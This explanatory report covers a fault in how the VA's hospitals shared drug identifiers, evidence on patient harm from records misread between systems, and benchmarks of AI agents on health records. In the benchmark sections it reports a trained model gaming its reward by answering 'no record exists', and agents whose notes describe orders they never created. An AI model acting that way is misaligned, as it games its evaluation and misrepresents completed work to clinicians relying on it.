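The VA's failure arose between its own hospitals, which used two different record systems. By 2023, five VA sites used the new system and 166 medical centres still used the older one. Veterans who travelled or moved might be patients at sites using each. VA OIG learned of the fault while inspecting a prescription backlog in Columbus, Ohio. Nurses there had also unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 drug orders by using a button marked "complete".

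Every drug in the VA has an identifying number. When a patient moved from a site with the new system to one with the older system, the number was supposed to travel as follows:

1. A doctor at the new-system site prescribes a drug, and the new system records the prescription with the drug's number.
2. The new system sends both to the Health Data Repository, a shared database of patients' drugs and allergies.
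3. When a doctor at an older site orders another drug for the same patient, the software there fetches the numbers from the repository. It uses them to check the new drug for dangerous interactions, duplicates and allergies.

The meaning changed at the second step. When the VA's mail-order pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together, an error in Oracle Health's code could give different drugs the same number as their records were sent to the repository. This pharmacy fills about 80% of the VA's outpatient prescriptions. When this happened, the patient received the right drugs and the chart in the new system was correct, but the copy that hospitals still using the old system relied on was wrong.

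The error could cause missed or false warnings. If a blood thinner entered the repository under a harmless drug's number, a doctor at an older site might get no warning when prescribing something dangerous alongside it. If the harmless drug had the blood thinner's number, the doctor might get a warning about a drug the patient was not taking.

On 31 March 2023, a clinician at an older site prescribed a drug for a patient from a new-system site, and the software reported an interaction with one of the patient's existing drugs. Staff knew the two drugs did not interact, and later that day pharmacy informaticists and the repository's technical staff traced the false warning to the shared numbers. The fault had existed for almost two and a half years, since the first site switched to the new system in October 2020. Some doctors may have dismissed other false warnings in that time, and nobody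 could have noticed when a warning failed to appear.

#### The patch and the data it left behind

Oracle Health corrected the code on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery. The patch gave new prescriptions the right numbers but did not correct those already in the repository. In December 2023, about 120,000 patients still had incorrect data in active prescriptions from before the patch, according to VA OIG. About 67,000 of these patients had received care and prescriptions at older sites.

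The VA first asked Oracle Health to resend the data, but its pharmacy council withdrew the request that November. Robert Silverman, who chaired the council, explained why at a congressional hearing in February 2024, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025). No process existed for resending the data or for correcting them inside the repository. Building one would have taken about six months and diverted money and attention from other repairs, and most of the prescriptions would have expired by then.

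So the VA let the faulty prescriptions expire. From November 2023, its staff regularly marked old prescriptions as inactive so that the safety checks would ignore them, and the VA expected to reach the last faulty one on 5 August 2024. This was a defensible way to clean up the database, but it left some patients exposed for 16 months after the patch and did not show which earlier checks had failed.

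At the hearing, Oracle executive vice president Mike Sicilia testified that the company had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the repository. But the VA confirmed in its written reply to the inspectors, dated two weeks after the hearing, that data sent before the patch were still in the repository with the wrong numbers.

#### The further errors

While investigating the shared numbers, staff found that other drug and allergy data in the repository were missing, duplicated or wrong. These faults were not limited to mail-order prescriptions. Some arose because the interface's specification covered dispensing a drug but not later changes to its status, such as a doctor's decision to stop it. A stopped drug could therefore still be listed as active at the older sites even when the interface worked as specified.

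The VA could not tell whose data these errors had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or a documented allergy at a new-system site as at risk. In September 2023 that meant about 190,000 people with prescriptions and 126,000 with allergies. About 68,000 were in both groups, for a total of about 250,000 people. That total counts everyone whose records might have been wrong, though some speakers at the hearing treated it as though all of them had experienced a problem.

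The VA planned to release a redesigned interface in February 2025. On February 6, VA OIG closed its recommendation on correcting the repository's data.

#### Why testing missed the fault

Before the interfaces went live, Oracle Health tested them under a plan from the VA office in charge of the new system. The plan focused on whether data travelled from the new system to the repository. It did not check that the data were accurate when staff at an older site used them, so a prescription with the wrong number would pass if it reached the repository.

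When the committee asked why testing had missed the problem, Sicilia said that much of the process was manual and that he was "not exactly sure" where it had broken down. David Case, the VA's deputy inspector general, told the committee the VA needed end-to-end tests.

Later evidence on the VA's testing is mixed. In March 2024 the new system went live at the Lovell Federal Health Care Center near Chicago, which the VA runs jointly with the Department of Defense. For *Documentation Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record Interface Testing* (2025), the VA Office of Inspector General examined the test records for 24 of its 100 interfaces and confirmed that the VA and Oracle Health had tested all 24. For four interfaces, however, testers had marked 17 tests as "passed" but all 177 steps within them as "no run", and only three of those tests had supporting attachments. The VA's testing director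 said its testers had watched another team do the work.

The inspectors examined data transmission but not hands-on testing by users, so their review cannot show whether a doctor at Lovell saw the right information. The VA's rules also exempted 56 of the 100 interfaces from testing before the launch because they already ran unmodified at other sites. Running at other sites is weak evidence that an interface works, since the identifier fault had gone unnoticed at live sites for more than two years. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, has warned that future launches risk prolonging earlier management problems until the VA fully implements GAO's recommendations.

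#### Manual checks and late warnings

From the day of the discovery, the VA told clinicians at older sites to check for interactions by hand whenever they prescribed for a patient from a new-system site. The check took several steps, including looking up the drugs in a reference database. One VA leader told the inspectors that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 drugs or more. If a patient already takes 15, a clinician adding one more has 15 pairs to consider.

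VA OIG found that the department's leaders had no process for confirming that frontline staff had received the instructions or performed the checks. The VA answered that every site had acknowledged its safety notice of June 2023. An acknowledgement shows that the notice arrived, but not that any doctor followed it. The notice came with an optional software reminder that identified patients from new-system sites.

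The VA did not notify patients until much later. In August 2023 a VA review team circulated a plan for writing to them, but it was marked as a draft, had no timetable and put nobody in charge of sending the letters. One leader told the inspectors in October that the facility had taken no action because the plan did not appear to be final. At the February hearing, VA officials promised to notify the patients. The inspectors closed their recommendation about notifying patients on 7 November 2024, 19 months after the discovery.

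#### What is known about harm

VA OIG describes a patient whose brain injury left them unable to make enough cortisol, a hormone people need to survive, and who took prednisone every day to replace it. Four days before the patient entered a residential treatment programme at an older site in spring 2023, a pharmacist there went through the medication list with them. The latest prednisone prescription, about a month old, was missing from the data from the new system. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and memory, did not take part in the review.

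On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner reviewed the list again. The patient answered some questions with "I don't know". According to the older system, the course of prednisone had ended at least three months before, so the nurse practitioner did not order it. The nurse practitioner also overrode a false interaction warning from the software about another drug. A similar warning led staff elsewhere to discover the identifier fault, but this one did not indicate that a vital drug was missing.

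On the fifth day the patient became withdrawn, then angry, and asked for more prednisone. A nurse said it was not on the list. The patient felt faint, looked up the prescription on a phone and handed the phone to the nurse, who could then read the order. An ambulance took the patient to a local emergency room, where staff gave prednisone, and the patient returned that evening.

The missing prescription in this case was one of the further errors, unrelated to the shared drug numbers. The case is therefore evidence that the repository's faults could endanger a patient, but not that the shared drug numbers did. Neil Evans, who led the VA's record programme, testified in February 2024 that the department had found no instance of harm from the interaction checks.

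The reliability of that finding depends on how thorough the search was. Two months earlier, a VA leader had reported no comprehensive plan to the inspectors for reviewing the care of patients who had used both kinds of site. VA OIG closed its recommendation for such a review on 19 May 2025 and did not publish a count of patients harmed with the closure. In December 2025, a VA spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that the vast majority of the cases the department had identified as harm were minor, but he was speaking about the new record system as a whole.

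## How often patients are known to have been harmed

Nobody appears to have counted how many patients were harmed because a value meant different things in the source and receiving systems. The closest figures come from staff reports, malpractice claims and surveys that cover health IT problems more broadly. These include few known injuries from poorly connected systems, but they mostly cover failures that somebody noticed.

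### Reports from hospital staff

Many hospitals ask staff to file a safety report when something harms a patient or nearly does. *An Analysis of Patient Safety Incident Reports Associated with Electronic Health Record Interoperability* (Adams, Howe and colleagues, 2017) started with 1.735 million such reports, filed from 2009 to 2016 in Pennsylvania and at a large health system in the mid-Atlantic states. Staff had marked 2,625 of them as related to health IT. Three coders read these and kept 209, or 8%, in which the EHR had failed to work properly with another system. The coders' agreement on a shared tenth of the reports was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

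Sixty of the 209 reports concerned drugs, 55 involved laboratory tests and 43 involved radiology. In these three areas, about two-thirds of the problems arose when the EHR was receiving information rather than sending it. At least 130 of the 209 arose within a single organisation, and only 37 clearly involved two organisations.

Five reports (2%) described harm to a patient. In another 111 (53%), the problem reached the patient but did no harm. Staff caught 55 problems before they reached a patient, sometimes by chance, and the other 38 reports described an unsafe condition without an incident. The person filing the report rated the level of harm, and often nobody had checked the account.

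The published examples are mostly lost messages. In one, a biopsy report never reached the chart. In another, a drug order never reached the pharmacy, so the patient missed a dose. Adams and colleagues excluded outages and wrong-patient selections, but they did not separate lost messages from values that arrived with a changed meaning. They also included only accounts that explicitly mentioned how the EHR had interacted with another system. A nurse who acts on a plausible value has no reason to mention the interface it came through, so this rule probably excluded many cases in which a value's meaning had changed.

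An investigation can find causes that the person filing the report missed. The VA's Informatics Patient Safety Office spent about 30 days on each voluntary report about the department's older EHR and tried to reproduce the fault with test patients. For *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns* (Meeks, Smith and colleagues, 2014), two researchers coded 100 consecutive closed investigations from 2009 to 2013. The most common problem, with 36 cases, was a screen that did not give users the information they needed. Software changes accounted for another 24.

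Some of the remaining cases involved differences in status. Radiology examinations that staff had cancelled in the EHR stayed active in the imaging system. In another case, a hospital temporarily put an admitted patient in an outpatient unit. When the patient moved to a ward, the EHR dropped some drugs from the active list because doctors had ordered them under outpatient status.

The clearest injury among the interface problems that Meeks and colleagues describe had a different cause, a network fault that stopped an emergency department's software from checking a patient's allergy list at another site. The patient was given a blood pressure drug that was on the list and had to be treated for an allergic reaction. Meeks and colleagues did not analyse outcomes across the 100 cases, so they give no share harmed to compare with the 2% in Adams and colleagues' reports.

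In England, a dedicated team managed 850 safety events in the national programme for health IT between September 2005 and November 2011. Twenty-two of them (3%) were associated with harm, including three deaths. Nearly a quarter affected at least ten people or more than one IT system. The analysis mainly divided problems into technical and human ones, and a difference in meaning between systems could fall under either.

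### Recent evidence from Sweden and Switzerland

The Swedish data cover few incidents but include a short description of each. Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, obtained 46 reports from a national repository and classified 31 as software problems. They attributed ten to interfaces with other software. Six of the ten involved two patients' records being active at once, and four involved delayed, missing or scrambled messages.

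The incidents that probably involved differences in meaning are under other headings. In one, which Jabin and Pan filed under record migration, a public dental system showed incorrect patient data because another region had delivered the wrong graphic codes. In five of the seven configuration problems, staff thought information was missing when the software had hidden it by design, usually to comply with privacy law. These look like differences of absence, since the blank meant "withheld" and staff took it to mean "not there".

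One of those five, in which expired prescriptions were not shown during a care session, is coded as "harm to a patient or an adverse event". Judging by these descriptions, about six of the 31 incidents involved differences in meaning, and one may have harmed a patient. There are too few reports to estimate a rate, but they suggest that counting only "interface" problems misses the relevant cases.

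Jabin and Hammar (2022), in *Issues with the Swedish e-prescribing system*, describe a similar problem among 24 incidents. A system did not cancel old prescriptions, and patients inadvertently kept taking drugs that were no longer current. The researchers classified this as a configuration problem too. The incidents came from 15 of the 74 people they contacted and from local databases that some of the 15 supplied, so the sample cannot show how common such errors are.

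A survey can pick up incidents that nobody reported. In December 2024, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, asked 20,245 Swiss physicians whether they thought any incident in their record system had put patient safety at risk in the past four weeks. Fewer than one in ten completed the survey, and 398 of them said yes, which the paper gives as 23.9%. This would be 20.6% of all 1,933 respondents, so the published figure presumably leaves out people who skipped the question.

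ChatGPT did the initial coding of the physicians' descriptions, and a researcher then grouped the incidents into themes. Schwappach and colleagues separated interoperability problems from outages, usability problems and wrong-patient errors more cleanly than most of the other counts do. But their interoperability group includes both missing and conflicting data, and unit errors appear elsewhere. For example, a default that gave a blood thinner in "pieces" instead of international units is listed as a system error. The consequences ranged from none to death, but the descriptions were too uneven for the researchers to grade severity.

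### Malpractice claims

Injuries are much more common in malpractice claims than in staff reports. Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic health record-related events in medical malpractice claims*, analysed 248 cases involving health IT from a database run by the insurer CRICO. More than 80% involved moderate or severe harm. The 2% in Adams and colleagues' reports is much lower largely because staff can report a near miss, whereas patients seldom sue unless they have been hurt. Neither percentage measures the chance that a fault will injure someone.

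CRICO's coding scheme separates user-related factors from system-related ones, and a misread unit could count as either. Ranum's *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* covers 216 claims closed by another insurer, The Doctors Company, between 2010 and 2018. Its categories look more precise, with separate lines for incompatible systems, failures to route data and "technology failure". In the example of a technology failure, a doctor typed "FLO" to order Flonase, a nasal spray, and the EHR selected the prostate drug Flomax, so that category is not limited to outages.

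Insurers' coding can also overstate the EHR's role. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings* (Krevat, Samuel and colleagues, 2023), two physicians reviewed summaries of 238 claims coded in CRICO's database as diagnostic errors with an EHR factor. They confirmed that 199 concerned diagnosis. They considered the EHR a potential contributor in 122 of these and not a contributor in 44, and could not tell in the other 33.

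Fifty-six of the 122 claims involved errors in interpreting data. These errors could include a D-dimer result read in the wrong unit or a tumour that a radiologist missed on a scan. Krevat and colleagues concluded that reports need finer categories.

The nearest category in each of these counts also takes in other kinds of fault:

| Study | Nearest category | Size | Other faults it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
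| Adams and colleagues | Interoperability | 209 of 2,625 health-IT reports | Orders and results that never arrived |
| Meeks and colleagues | Interfaces between systems | 17 of 100 investigations | Network failures, screens showing different patients |
| Jabin and Pan | Interfaces with other software | 10 of 31 software incidents | Two patients' records active at once |
| Schwappach and colleagues | Interoperability and integration | 34 of 385 incidents | Missing data, copying by hand |
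| Ranum | Incompatible systems | 5 of 216 claims | Any lack of integration |

### Why the true rate is unknown

Researchers cannot calculate a rate because they do not know how many patients were harmed by differences in meaning, or how often someone relied on a transferred record. Without the second number, even the ranking of problems is hard to interpret. Drugs may top Adams and colleagues' list because pharmacy interfaces are unusually faulty, or because hospitals handle so many drug orders.

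The first number is too low by an unknown amount. An injury is counted only if someone recognises it, traces it to the record and reports it. Suppose differences in meaning harm 1,000 patients. If staff recognise a fifth of the injuries as separate from the patient's illness, trace half of those to the record and report a tenth of what they trace, the database receives ten reports. The first two proportions are invented. The third is based on Meeks and colleagues, who put the share of medical errors captured by reporting at under 10%.

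Recognizing that an error harmed a patient is probably the hardest step when the misread value is plausible, as it was with the English heart-risk scores. For example, a patient whose dose is too low because of a unit error gets worse, but patients often get worse on the right dose too.

Staff also report some kinds of fault more readily than others. In the Swiss survey, physicians had formally reported 70.5% of incidents involving crashes and slow systems, but only 36.9% of wrong-patient errors and 29.7% of usability problems. About half of all incidents had not been formally reported, and 17.6% of the physicians had told nobody. Schwappach and colleagues add that some vendors' contracts restrict clinicians from sharing screenshots of safety problems. Databases of formal reports therefore probably overrepresent crashes relative to less obvious faults. The survey has a similar weakness, since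 physicians could only describe incidents they noticed.

Even a reported injury can be put in the wrong category. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which about 98.8% of reports coded as unrelated to health IT were coded correctly. If the same 1.2% error rate applies to their own database, about 21,000 health-IT reports went unread, roughly eight times as many as the coders reviewed.

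The estimates also depend on the choice of reports. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality of Care* (Li, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies, including a second study of Pennsylvania's reports. That second study attributed 18% of EHR-related events to interoperability, compared with 8% in Adams and colleagues' study. Both used the same reporting system, so much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers selected and coded the reports.

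Some research does have a denominator, but it measures the overall effect of sharing records, not how often differences in meaning harm patients. One study in the review followed 241,510 hospital patients with diabetes while their hospitals introduced a record shared with outpatient clinics. Li and colleagues report no significant change in emergency visits within 30 days of discharge (16.4% and 16.7%) or in readmissions. This is some evidence against a large net effect in either direction, but a shared record can help some patients and harm others without changing the totals. Across all 12 studies, the reviewers found signs of better medication safety, but the outcomes and the quality of the research varied too much to measure the effect with confidence.

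### Whether few known injuries mean a small risk

Perhaps few injuries are known because few occur. Sarah Corley, vice chair of an association of EHR vendors, said in Schenker's (2016) *EHR safety goes to court* that EHR-related safety problems were minimal. She pointed out that they figured in less than 1% of malpractice claims, despite the wide use of EHRs.

There is some evidence that differences in meaning between record systems rarely cause sudden, obvious injuries. Most of the reported problems did no harm, and clinicians caught many of them in time. The British regulator judged the risk from the faulty heart scores to be low, and the VA said it had found no injuries from the wrong drug identifiers. If such injuries were common, hospitals would probably have recorded more of them.

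The claims figure is weak evidence of how often patients are harmed, because it compares EHR-related lawsuits with other lawsuits rather than with the number of patients treated. Patients also can't blame the record unless they learn that someone misread it, and a patient who is told only that the disease progressed has no reason to ask whether that happened.

The more likely injuries are to be noticed and reported, the more informative a low count is. Injuries from a crashed system or a missing drug order often would be noticed, because staff are waiting for something that does not arrive. When a misread value looks plausible, a handful of reports could mean either that harm is rare and usually noticed or that it is fairly common and seldom noticed, and the existing counts are not enough to determine which. Researchers could learn more by comparing a random sample of transferred values with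 their sources and following up the patients whose values had changed meaning.

### Reports of AI errors

Hospitals have only recently had a dedicated place to report problems with AI. In August 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools used in patient care. In *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026), ECRI had ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the year's patient safety concerns.

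ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. According to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026), 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure. These are percentages of leaders, so they don't measure what share of AI outputs were wrong or what share of patients were affected. They also combine every kind of error, so an invented diagnosis counts the same as a real result read in the wrong unit.

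ECRI investigates the reports and tells whoever submitted them what it found. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a tally of the AI reports. In November it announced plans to work with the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the tracking method.

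## How AI agents perform on health records and mixed databases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so unlike incident reports, it can show how often AI agents misread records. It also catches plausible mistakes that a user would miss. On benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026, agents made many mistakes in finding and interpreting data. But the health benchmarks mostly use synthetic records or records from a single hospital, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how well agents handle values whose meaning differs between institutions.

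### Questions about one patient's chart

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) provided an early baseline. It adapted 2,931 questions that hospital staff had suggested for an earlier benchmark, each about a single patient. The patients' charts came from a FHIR-format version of MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital.

The average chart contained about 9,000 items, far more than the models could read at once, so an agent had to choose which ones to fetch. Most questions needed two items or fewer. About 24% of the questions had an empty answer because the chart contained no matching record.

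The best agent could fetch records in several rounds and run Python code on them. It answered 50% of the questions correctly when running on OpenAI's o4-mini, and between 44% and 47% with three other models. Without the code tool, o4-mini scored 20%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's agents would probably do better.

The wrong answers are more informative than the score. For one question, the agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 breaths per minute that day. It searched for 9279-1, the LOINC code for respiratory rate, but this dataset uses a local code, 220210. The search returned nothing, and the agent replied that there was no such observation, although the chart had a reading of 21 at 2 a.m.

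Another agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid. It fetched the right prescriptions and looked for the drug's name inside each one. The dataset keeps the name in a separate linked item, so the agent counted zero instead of one.

When searching laboratory results, agents often filtered by a test's display text, the name meant for human readers, when they should have used its code. Display text is unreliable for searching because one hospital may label the same test in several ways. In the respiratory rate example, however, the agent failed because it relied on the standard code. No fixed preference for codes or names would have avoided both errors, so the agent has to check how the hospital recorded the data before it searches.

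#### Learning one server's habits

Agents can learn a hospital's conventions through practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The model attempted each question eight times, a second AI model marked the answers, and training made the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. Its score on 424 validation questions rose from 20% to 77%. The best model tested without this training, the much larger GLM-5, scored 59%.

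Knorr and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model learning how this server stores its data. That is good evidence that missing local knowledge, and not only weak reasoning, had limited the model's performance. But they tested it only on the server where it had practised, and some of the habits that raised the score could produce errors at another hospital.

The model first learned to answer that no record existed, because this was the easiest way to earn a reward. That answer was correct for 110 of the 424 questions, so an agent that always gave it would have scored about 26% without looking up any data. Later the model became better at finding data but less accurate on questions with no matching record.

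### When the chart does not support the question

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents notice when a question has no supported answer. It contains pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV and uses 1,008 of the pairs for testing. Each pair has one question that the patient's chart can answer and a second version with a single condition changed so that the chart no longer supports an answer.

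In one example, the agent has to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The chart shows 10 units of insulin at 9:00, but the high potassium result is from 10:00 and there is no insulin after it. The correct answer is that there was no such dose. An agent that ignores the times reports the 10 units, which is a real entry in the right patient's chart.

Seven models averaged 62.2% success on the supported questions and 37.9% on the unsupported ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on both, with 83.4% and 58.4%.

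The drop overstates how often the agents gave a false answer, because Qiao and colleagues also counted a refusal as a failure if the agent did not support it with adequate evidence from the chart. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of the unsupported questions, but only 35.3% of those refusals met this requirement. The rule is strict but reasonable, since an agent that searches for the wrong code also finds nothing.

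Failures often occurred even though the agent's database queries and code ran without errors. This happened in 42.4% of GPT-5.4's attempts at the unsupported questions. The model was also inconsistent, and when given four attempts at each question, it succeeded at least once on 82.4% of them but all four times on only 44.5%.

Telling the models to check their evidence changed their scores on unsupported questions by only −0.5 to +6.1 percentage points. Training helped much more, raising the score of one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6% on these questions and also improving its score on supported ones.

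In a third of the pairs, the record exists but the value is missing or contradicts what the question assumes, which is fairly close to the problem of misread fields. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.8% of the unsupported questions in this group. However, Qiao and colleagues altered only the questions, not the database. An agent can pass by noticing that a prescription is inactive when the question assumes it is active, without having to find out that the pharmacy and the doctor mean different things by "active".

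### Longer tasks that change the record

Some benchmarks also require agents to act on what they read. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from Stanford cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent had to read the chart, decide on a plan, create any orders and write the documentation. A task took 27 tool calls on average.

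GPT-5.5 did best of 12 models, completing 46% of tasks on a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks in all three of its runs. Liu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints. Of the checkpoints GPT-5.5 failed, 42.5% concerned clinical reasoning and only 10% concerned fetching data. The model usually reached roughly the right conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

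The low share of retrieval errors is partly a result of how Liu and colleagues prepared the records. Before the tests began, they mapped the records to standard terminologies, such as LOINC for laboratory results, so the agents did not have to cope with results filed only under a local name such as CREA.

In one common failure, the agents described the correct order in their notes but never created it in the EHR. A colleague who read only the note could reasonably think the test had been ordered.

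*FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks involving appointments and genetic testing, checking both the agent's reply and the state of the server afterwards. It compared five versions of an agent, with and without access to the FHIR specification and a long-term memory. Memory reduced mistakes such as choosing the wrong tool or confusing one type of FHIR item with another, and the best version with memory improved success by 9.1% on new tasks. Like Knorr and colleagues' training, memory could lead an agent to apply one hospital's conventions at another where they are wrong.

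### The same medication list in four formats

The layout of a record can affect what a model extracts from it. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave five open-weight models the prescription histories of 200 synthetic patients and asked them to list every drug with the status "active". The models received each history in four formats: raw FHIR data, a table, plain sentences and a timeline. Pator scored the lists with F1, which equals 1 for a perfect list and falls if a model includes wrong drugs or leaves out right ones.

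The best layout depended on the size of the model:

| Model | Raw FHIR data | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.874 |

The fifth model, BioMistral-7B, had extra training on medical papers but none in following instructions, and scored zero throughout.

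The sentence version had an advantage partly because it listed the active drugs first, under their own heading, so the program that wrote it had already done most of the sorting. The timeline mixed old and current prescriptions, and the largest model scored zero for 25 of the 200 patients when it read their records in that format.

The models missed active drugs more often than they listed wrong ones, especially the smaller models when a patient took more than about seven to ten drugs. A missing drug is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one because it does not appear on the list.

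The largest model's near-perfect score measures how accurately it copied the status field, and doesn't show whether it would flag an outdated status. Pator counted a drug as current if its status field contained "active", and the prompt told the models to use the same rule. If a doctor had stopped a drug but the source system still showed it as active, listing it would have counted as correct.

### Agents that combine several databases

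Outside medicine, researchers have tested agents on data from several systems. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, first studied six companies building data agents, including one in healthcare. Their Data Agent Benchmark reproduces difficulties these companies described. Each of its 104 questions requires data from at least two databases.

In 73% of the questions, the identifier for the same thing is written differently across databases. In 62%, the agent needs knowledge that is not in the data, for example that a share's volatility should be calculated from prices adjusted for stock splits. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

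#### One task, step by step

One question is which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have an average rating of exactly 5.0. The books are in one database and the reviews in another.

| | Book database | Review database |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier column | book_id | purchase_id |
| Example value | bid_123 | bref_123 |
| Also contains | Title, category, free-text details | Rating, review text, date |

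1. The agent reads the descriptions of both databases. It finds no column for language, and no column name for the identifier that both databases share.
2. It selects the books in the right category and looks for their language, which appears only within a sentence in the "details" column. An agent that searches the "description" column instead will miss it.
3. It tries to connect books to reviews by matching book_id with purchase_id. None of the values match exactly, and an agent that stopped here would report that no book qualifies.
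4. It prints some values from each column and sees that they differ only in the prefix. It removes the prefixes, matches the numbers and checks that most reviews now have a book.
5. It averages the ratings for each book and keeps those that come to 5.0.

The third step can go wrong in the same way as the search for respiratory rate, because an agent can mistake an empty result for an answer. Current agents handle this case well, and all three got 93% on the set of questions about books.

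AI agents did much worse when the mismatch followed no simple rule. In a set of questions about government contracts, Ma and colleagues swapped similar characters in the identifiers, such as 0 and O, and wrote amounts in various ways, including "1.5M" and "one million five hundred thousand dollars". The agents scored between 34% and 50%.

The fourth step would be dangerous in medicine. Ma and colleagues split a single dataset into two databases and changed the identifiers, so matching numbers refer to the same book. Hospitals number their patients independently, so patient 123 at one hospital is usually a different person from patient 123 at another. An agent that learned to strip prefixes until the numbers matched could merge two different patients' charts. To match patients safely, it would need other evidence, such as names and dates of birth.

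#### Hints and errors

By default, the agents received notes about the problems in each dataset, including one saying that the two book columns referred to the same books. Removing these notes changed average scores by at most four percentage points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. In one case, an agent abandoned a correct answer because of a note about damaged identifiers, although the damage did not affect that question.

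The notes did make agents search more. On the government contracts, Gemini made 48.9 tool calls per attempt with the notes and 22.7 without them, because it then had no warning to look for damaged identifiers. Its accuracy barely changed, at 40% with the notes and 42% without. Evidently, an agent can be told about a mismatch and still be unable to repair it.

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 196 failed attempts, and it attributed 57% to faulty execution, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. These percentages are rough, since a human reviewer who checked 30 of the attempts fully agreed with GPT-5's classification on only 20. In one case of faulty execution, a search of cancer records for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and gave patients the wrong gender.

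### Blanks, wrong columns and wrong scales

An agent can also build the mappings between systems itself. ELT-Bench tests this with 100 tasks in which an agent extracts data from several sources, loads it into one warehouse and transforms it into tables with specified columns. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these tasks. It loaded all the data in 96 of them, but only 23% of the finished tables matched the answer key.

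Zanoli and colleagues then investigated 660 columns that did not match. They found that the benchmark itself was responsible for a third of the mismatches:

| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty query logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent: wrong way of joining tables | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent: wrong source table or column | 38 | 5.8% |
| Agent: missing knowledge of the subject | 16 | 2.4% |
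| Agent: identifiers generated differently | 6 | 0.9% |
| Agent: blanks misinterpreted | 4 | 0.6% |
| Benchmark: correct result marked wrong | 156 | 23.6% |
| Benchmark: ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Benchmark: error in the answer key | 30 | 4.5% |

After they corrected the marking and removed the columns with unreliable answers, the agent's score rose from 23% to 33%.

Of the agent's 442 errors, 58 (about 13%) fell into the three categories closest to a difference in meaning: wrong sources, missing knowledge and misinterpreted blanks. Ordinary programming mistakes were far more common, as they were in the Data Agent Benchmark. But some errors counted as programming mistakes may be misreadings of the data, because a query built on a wrong assumption about the data can also look like faulty logic.

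The errors with blanks resemble those in medical records. The agent sometimes replaced a blank with zero, left blanks out of a ratio that should have included them, or wrote the word "Null" as if it were a value. In some databases, blanks meant different things in different columns, so a rule that worked for one column failed for another. In other cases the agent assumed a convention without checking the data, for instance by searching for "USA" when the data contained "United States".

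One task asked for each country's "growth rate". The agent gave Aruba's as 0.0441, while the answer key had 4.41, meaning per cent, and all 178 countries with a value differed by exactly the same factor of 100. Zanoli and colleagues reasonably corrected the marking to accept the agent's results, since the task had not specified a scale. But a program that expected percentages would treat 0.0441 as growth of less than a twentieth of one per cent. For anyone studying differences in meaning, this is a real failure, though it was caused by the missing specification rather than the agent's arithmetic.

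### What a single institution's records leave out

The health benchmarks rarely require an agent to reconcile two sets of conventions. FHIR-AgentBench and EHR-RobustGym both use the Boston records, PhysicianBench uses Stanford's, and Pator's synthetic patients all come from one program. Once an agent finds where one of these datasets stores respiratory rate, it can look in the same place for every patient. With records from two hospitals, it would have to find the measurement in each and decide whether the results are comparable.

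Looking at sample records does not always show an agent what a value means. It helped with the book identifiers and would have helped with respiratory rate, because code 220210 comes with the label "Respiratory Rate", which an agent can see by printing one record. But if an interface has dropped the unit type from a laboratory's D-dimer results, looking at more of them will not reveal it. The agent needs information from outside the record, or it has to recognise that it cannot interpret the number.

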